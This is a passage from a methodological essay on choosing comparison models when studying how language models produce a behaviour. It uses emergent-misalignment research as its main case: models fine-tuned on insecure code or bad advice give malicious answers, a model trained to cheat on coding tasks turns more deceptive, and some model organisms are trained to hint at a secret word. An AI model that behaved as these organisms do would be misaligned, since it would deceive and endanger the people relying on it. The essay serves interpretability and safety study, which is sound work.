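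The most informative experiment would then ablate F and G, separately and together, in each of a random sample of exhibiting models. Suppose that the sample contains 20 models and that each ablation either removes the behaviour or leaves it intact. Different arrangements lead to different results:

| Arrangement | Models that lose the behaviour without F | Without G | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
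| Every model uses F | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Half use F and half use G | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Every model has both, and either is enough | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| F and G are two steps in one mechanism | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The first and last patterns would support a single mechanism, while the second would show that there are at least two. The third can be detected only by removing both features together, because a team that removed them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If some models kept the behaviour after both F and G were removed, there would be another mechanism to find.

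The second pattern is a double dissociation. Random damage can also produce one, so the team should check that removing other components of similar size does not divide the models the same way, and that each model gives the same result on new prompts. The team should also report results for each model, because an average would hide the split.

Real results are likely to be less tidy. Some models may use a mixture of mechanisms, as some networks between the clock and pizza algorithms appear to. Even if all 20 models depended on F, other models from the same recipe that show the behaviour could still work in another way. The result also wouldn't show how models from a different recipe work, because they may have learned the same behaviour by other means.

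## Which models make a fair comparison

A model that lacks the behaviour is a useful comparison only if it is otherwise similar to the model that shows it. When a behaviour appears during fine-tuning, a team can often choose to compare the fine-tuned model with its base model, an earlier checkpoint, a sibling trained with another seed, a sibling trained on altered data, or another developer's model. The choice affects which internal differences the team finds, and many of those differences may be unrelated to the behaviour.

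### What each comparison leaves open

| Comparison model | What it shares with the exhibiting model | What else could explain an internal difference |
|---|---|---|
| Base model before fine-tuning | Architecture and pretraining | Anything fine-tuning changed, including the effects of its topic and format |
| Earlier checkpoint | The training run up to that point | Anything the model learned afterwards |
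| Sibling with another seed | Architecture, data and settings | Chance differences unrelated to the behaviour |
| Sibling trained on altered data | Architecture, settings and usually the base model | Anything else that changed with the data, such as its tone |
| Another developer's model | Perhaps only the general type of architecture | Almost anything |

The base model is usually the easiest comparison to obtain, but it differs from the model that shows the behaviour in everything that fine-tuning changed. An earlier checkpoint has fewer differences if the team saved one shortly before the behaviour appeared. With sibling models, trained the same way from different random seeds, a team needs many of them to separate the chance differences related to the behaviour from the rest. If nearly every run shows the behaviour, there may be no sibling without it to compare.

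Researchers can deliberately create a model without the behaviour by altering the training data, but what they learn depends on what they altered. Another developer's model is a poor choice for explaining why one model shows a behaviour and another does not, though it can help test whether models that show the behaviour share a mechanism.

Using two comparison models can reveal more than using either alone. Suppose a team fine-tunes one copy of a base model on bad medical advice and another on good medical advice, then measures the average activity of three features.

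| | Base model | Good-advice sibling | Bad-advice model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature P | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature Q | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Feature R | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Compared with the base model, the bad-advice model has higher activity in P and Q. P also rose in the sibling, so that rise probably reflects the medical topic, while Q changed only in the bad-advice model. Compared with the sibling, the bad-advice model has higher activity in Q and lower activity in R. A team with only these two models might conclude that bad advice suppressed R, when in fact good advice raised it.

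### Matching away the effect

Teams may try to make a comparison fairer by choosing models with similar abilities. This can hide a real effect if the mechanism they are looking for produces those abilities, a problem epidemiologists call overmatching.

Suppose feature F helps models keep track of long documents, and models that do this well are more likely to obey instructions hidden in a document. A team has 200 models with F and 200 without. Of the models with F, 180 pass a test of reading long documents, compared with 20 of those without. Whether or not they have F, half of the models that pass obey hidden instructions, and so do 10% of those that fail.

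The behaviour therefore appears in 92 of the 200 models with F (46%) and 28 of the 200 without it (14%), so F more than triples the behaviour's frequency. This difference disappears if the team pairs each model that shows the behaviour with one that doesn't but had the same test result.

| | Number of models | Models with F |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibiting models | 120 | 92 (77%) |
| All non-exhibiting models | 280 | 108 (39%) |
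| Non-exhibiting models matched on the test | 120 | 92 on average (77%) |

F affects the behaviour only by improving how well models read long documents, and the team has made that ability equal in both groups. Accounting for the pairs in the analysis would not help, because the odds ratio is 1 even when the team does so correctly. The matched comparison tests only whether F affects the behaviour in some way other than through that ability.

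A team that wants to measure the whole effect of F should match models on features that were set before F could develop, such as architecture, training data and planned length of training. Matching on the finished models' test scores is riskier, because F may have affected those scores.

### A quality filter that creates an effect

Discarding poor models can cause the opposite error, making an irrelevant mechanism look important. Suppose a team trains 400 models. Half develop mechanism M, and half have a lucky training run, L. The two are independent, so each combination occurs in 100 models. A model passes the team's quality check if it has M, L or both, but the behaviour depends only on L.

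| | Models trained | Models that pass | Passing models that show the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| M and L | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| M only | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| L only | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Across all 400 models, the behaviour appears in half of those with M and half of those without it. Among the 300 that pass, it appears in half of the 200 with M and all 100 without it. M would therefore seem to make the behaviour less likely, although it has no effect on it.

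Quality is a collider here, since M and L both affect it. Including models that lack the behaviour does not prevent the error, because the filter has already removed some of them. A less strict filter causes a smaller error. If half of the models with neither M nor L also passed, 100 of the 150 passing models without M (67%) would show the behaviour, compared with 50% of those with M.

The team can correct the mistake by testing the discarded models for both M and the behaviour. It could also choose a quality standard that M cannot affect, though this may be hard when M influences many abilities.

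### Control models for emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with an insecure program, made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to coding. The comparison models, fine-tuned on secure programs, did not show this emergent misalignment, so fine-tuning on code could not by itself explain the change.

Another control kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. Models trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned either, so insecure code alone was not enough, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter.

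Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended this design at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used GPT-4o to write correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers with three random seeds. Only the incorrect answers made it broadly misaligned. Since each subject had both correct and incorrect answers, the subject alone could not explain the difference.

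The team also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice made this version misaligned too, so the misalignment did not depend on weakening earlier safety training.

The models might still have copied some hidden pattern from answers that another model wrote when told to be wrong. To test this, the researchers trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding its own incorrect answers. It received only a score for each answer, yet it also became misaligned. The controls were models rewarded for correct answers.

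### What the comparisons found inside the models

To find features related to misalignment, the OpenAI team first compared the models with GPT-4o before fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and measured each feature's activity on 44 prompts. They numbered the features by how much their activity increased on average in nine models trained on obviously incorrect answers.

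The team then steered the model by adding each leading feature's direction to its activity, and measured how misaligned the answers became. Feature 10, which responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect. The team had found this feature by comparing the model with its base model, but the nine features whose activity had increased more were not among the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

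The sibling models trained on correct answers provided a further test. The change in feature 10 separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the subjects the team examined. This test was not fully independent, because the team had also used some of the misaligned models to choose the feature. However, the team reports that it could consistently find the most relevant features using a single misaligned model.

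Some models with no measured misalignment had higher activity in feature 10. This activity rose substantially when only 5% of the training answers were incorrect, but among the mixtures tested, misalignment first appeared at 25% incorrect answers for health advice and 75% for code. A model trained to cheat on coding tasks also scored zero for misalignment but had higher activity in feature 10, and it was more deceptive in other tests. Using such models as controls that lack the behaviour could make the feature seem less closely related to misalignment than it is.

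The researchers also replaced incoherent answers with new samples, and in the reward experiments they chose the latest checkpoint that stayed below set limits on incoherence. This helps to distinguish malice from nonsense, but it also filters for quality. Models trained on obviously incorrect answers gave more absurd or satirical responses, which counted as incoherent, so the filter may contribute to the slightly higher misalignment found after training on subtly incorrect answers.

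### Benign siblings from the start

A follow-up used siblings to find the features in the first place. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on good or bad medical, legal and security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the answers from models trained on bad advice were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% from their siblings. For each feature i, the team calculated

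Δᵢ = average activity in the misaligned model − average activity in the aligned sibling

Changes that came from the subject alone should cancel out in this difference. Even so, most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no apparent connection with alignment. Many concerned conversation structure or particular tokens. The size of a feature's increase also did not predict how much misalignment it caused when the researchers steered with it.

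The researchers read descriptions of the features and chose about 30 candidates per model. When used for steering, 20% of these candidates made aligned models misaligned. To check whether any feature that had changed would do the same, the researchers also steered with 50 random features from the same lists of 200. For each feature, they recorded the highest misalignment rate it produced without making answers too incoherent. In the three models whose averages they report, this rate averaged between 0.06% and 0.20% for the random features and between 2.2% and 4.6% for the chosen ones. The misalignment therefore depended on which features they chose and was not a general effect of steering.

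Even these related models differed in more than misalignment. Llama gave incoherent answers 17.9% of the time after training on bad security advice, but 2.1% after training on good advice. Some features could have changed because the model became incoherent. The team also used only one random seed, so it could not tell which differences would recur in another pair of runs.

Vetter and colleagues found that refusal, crisis response and empathetic language features were less active in misaligned models than in their aligned siblings, and describe bad advice as suppressing them. But these features could instead have become more active in the aligned siblings, like feature R in the earlier example. Comparing both models with the base model would distinguish the two explanations. Steering some of these features upwards reduced misalignment, which supports a causal role but does not show which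 kind of training changed them.

Steering can also exaggerate how much a feature contributed to the original behaviour. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 produced a misalignment rate of 62%, although fine-tuning had produced at most 35%. In Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing the features that most strongly caused misalignment did not reverse it across all three subjects. A feature that can produce misalignment may therefore not be the one that caused it after a particular kind of training.

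*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids one source of selection by identifying the relevant part of the model's internal state before training any misaligned models. It also compares that part's effects with those of matched random parts. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes tracking internal changes throughout fine-tuning in misaligned models and benign controls. This would combine the advantages of checkpoints and siblings, since a change that occurs at the same point in both groups is unlikely to explain why only one becomes misaligned.

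### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The base model can be a particularly misleading comparison for a model organism fine-tuned on only one narrow subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 such organisms, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Some had learned false facts, some gave clues to a secret word, and six showed emergent misalignment.

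The team ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 ordinary texts, then averaged the difference in their internal activity at each of the first five tokens. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, yet the differences often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. For a model trained on risky financial advice, they pointed to words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". Adding the difference to the organism's activity made it write about investments even when asked for a joke.

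An automated investigator that could see these differences identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the model organisms. The best investigator that could only talk to the models did so in 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions and the first could ask only five.

This success does not necessarily mean that the investigator found the mechanism behind the behaviour. A model trained on sound financial advice would probably also have internal traces of stocks and investments. Comparing the two models would filter out much of what they share because of the subject and leave differences more relevant to the quality of the advice.

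The traces remained useful when the team compared model organisms fine-tuned to hold false beliefs with the original pretrained model, before any chat training. The narrow fine-tuning still stood out, even though this comparison also included all the changes from chat training. General chat training alone left little or no readable trace of this kind. Methods that work well on narrow model organisms may therefore work less well on behaviours that arise during ordinary development.

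Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces were a form of overfitting. To test this, they replaced the organism's activity along the trace with the original model's activity. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data. Two also became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace had made them too specialised. The third became slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing activity along other directions had a similar effect in that model.

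Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data made the traces much weaker. For one model, one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones was enough to reduce them to the normal level, but the model also learned the intended false facts less well. When comparing models trained with and without unrelated text, weaker traces could therefore be due to either a less visible mechanism or a weaker behaviour.

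### Matching how strongly models show a behaviour

In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues separated these two possibilities by training models that showed the same behaviour about equally often. They trained 61 models directly and another 96 on the outputs of those models, a process called distillation. All are based on OLMo 2 or Gemma 3 models with about 1 billion parameters.

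The researchers trained models to express false facts about baking cakes, favour Italian food or mention submarines when discussing military matters. They used seven training methods, which relied on example conversations, documents that implied the behaviour, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The most realistic method built the behaviour into the preference training that OLMo's developers had used, instead of adding it afterwards.

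The team adjusted the learning rate and amount of data to keep most models within six percentage points of a reference model for the same behaviour. Two cake models fell slightly outside that range. In OLMo, for example, the reference models expressed the false cake facts on 30.6% of relevant prompts, preferred Italian food on 11.5% and mentioned submarines on 80.5%. Ordinary OLMo, the untrained comparison, already mentioned submarines on 20.7% of military prompts.

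The team then tried to identify each behaviour from the models' internals using four methods. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Steering uses differences in that activity to change a model's answers. The logit lens translates internal activity into likely words, and the Jacobian lens does the same but also corrects for how representations change between layers.

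Even when models behaved similarly, the behaviour was much easier to identify in some than in others. Activation oracles identified it correctly 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but only 16.3% in models distilled from them. The behaviour built into OLMo's normal preference training was often among the hardest to identify. No training method consistently produced the most interpretable models across all behaviours and both types of base model.

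Mixing in unrelated data also had inconsistent effects. Across eight comparisons in OLMo, it made activation oracles substantially less accurate twice and more accurate twice, with little change in the other four. This differs from what Minder and colleagues found, possibly because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour roughly equal, though the studies also used different models and methods.

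Matching models on the behaviour was appropriate because the team wanted to know how training affects what researchers can read from a model's internals. It would be inappropriate in a study of why only some models show the behaviour. All the trained models show it, and the team's study does not establish which internal differences cause it.

### Ancestors, siblings and excluded models

Szablewski and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on the comparison model. In most of their analyses, they compared each organism with an ancestor, the latest checkpoint that all models for that behaviour shared before preference training. They repeated some comparisons with a sibling that had received ordinary preference training but had not learned the unusual behaviour.

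Comparisons with the ancestor and with the sibling often gave similar results for activation oracles and steering, but widely different results for the logit lens. The ancestor had not undergone the ordinary preference training, so some of the words that appeared when it was used for comparison could reflect that training instead of the added behaviour. The sibling controls for this better, but it saw the data in another order, which introduces chance differences.

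Even the ranking of organisms can depend on whether a comparison model is used. For the Italian food behaviour, activation oracles did about equally well on all the training methods when they read each model by itself, but some methods became much easier to interpret than others when the oracles read differences from an ancestor. A team could therefore mistake an effect of its comparison for a property of the organism.

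Changing the order of the training data had little effect in most of the cake models, so chance is less likely to explain the differences between training methods. But the team repeated only the cake experiments, and activation oracles and steering had limited success with that behaviour. Random variation might be greater for behaviours that are easier to interpret.

The researchers' main results exclude the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, because these revealed the behaviour in ordinary answers and an investigator could guess it without examining their internals. The researchers also left out the corresponding Gemma models for consistency, along with eight models distilled from the excluded ones. They removed one other distilled model because it was incoherent, leaving 87 of the original 96.

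These exclusions make sense when the aim is to measure how much internal methods add to what ordinary conversation reveals. But they also remove models that expressed the behaviour too broadly, so the remaining submarine models do not represent everything the training methods can produce. The results cannot be used to compare training on documents with the other methods for that behaviour.

The study is also limited because its behaviours are harmless, its models are small, and its most realistic method changes only one stage of training. It matches models on how often they show one behaviour, but they may differ in other ways. Testing the same behaviour at several strengths would show more clearly how strength affects what the methods can find.

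### Choosing cases by cause instead of outcome

Statistical simulations can show which ways of choosing a comparison recover an effect when the true answer is known. Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019), in *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research*, did this for researchers who compare just two cases. They assumed that an outcome y depends on a cause of interest x, another known influence z and random noise:

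y = x + z + noise

The true effect of x is 1. Each main simulation created 100 cases, chose two according to a rule, and estimated the effect by dividing the difference in their outcomes by the difference in their x values. Each of the 11 rules was tested in 1,000 simulations and scored by its root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared distance between the estimates and the true effect.

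| How to choose the two cases | Error when the true effect is 1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 17.35 |
| Most different outcomes | 12.79 |
| Most similar values of z | 6.93 |
| Most different outcomes and values of x | 2.05 |
| Most different outcomes and values of x, with similar values of z | 1.56 |
| Most different values of x | 0.41 |
| Most different values of x, with similar values of z | 0.36 |

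The best simple rule was to choose cases that differ greatly in the suspected cause but little in the other known influence. Selecting for different outcomes as well made the estimate worse, because extreme outcomes often result partly from unusual noise.

The largest errors in the table are less stable than they look. If two cases have almost the same value of x, dividing by that small difference can produce an enormous estimate. For example, the error for random choice was 6.0 in simulations with 60 cases but 17.3 with 100. The ranking of the rules is therefore more reliable than exact ratios, such as one rule being 50 times better than another.

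Even the best rules became less reliable when x was closely related to z or had a weak effect. Their error also roughly doubled when the outcome was yes or no instead of a number. Interpretability researchers could often avoid this loss of information by recording how often a model shows a behaviour, such as the percentage of its answers that are misaligned, instead of whether it passes some threshold.

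Researchers can use the best rule only after they suspect that some cause, F, explains a behaviour. They can then look for two sibling models with the same architecture and training data but very different strengths of F, and measure the behaviour in both. They cannot use the rule to discover F, and Plümper and colleagues explicitly exclude exploratory research from their conclusions.

Choosing models by F also takes more internal measurement than a case-control study, because the team has to measure F in every candidate before choosing a pair. This becomes practical if a program can recognise F automatically, for instance from an attention pattern.

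The warning against choosing by outcome does not apply directly to case-control studies, because they estimate an odds ratio. The simulations estimate a numerical effect from a single pair, and such an estimate is more vulnerable to unusual cases. The simulations also assume that researchers know the other important influence and can measure it. Two sibling models may match on every recorded setting and still differ in thousands of internal features, any of which could affect the behaviour.

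Researchers can sometimes train a pair of neural networks with different amounts of F instead of searching for one. Leavitt and Morcos did this when they changed how selective the neurons in image classifiers became. Training several pairs, each from a different seed, would help separate the effect of F from the peculiarities of any one run. But the training change that strengthens F may alter other features too, so researchers would still need to check for those differences.
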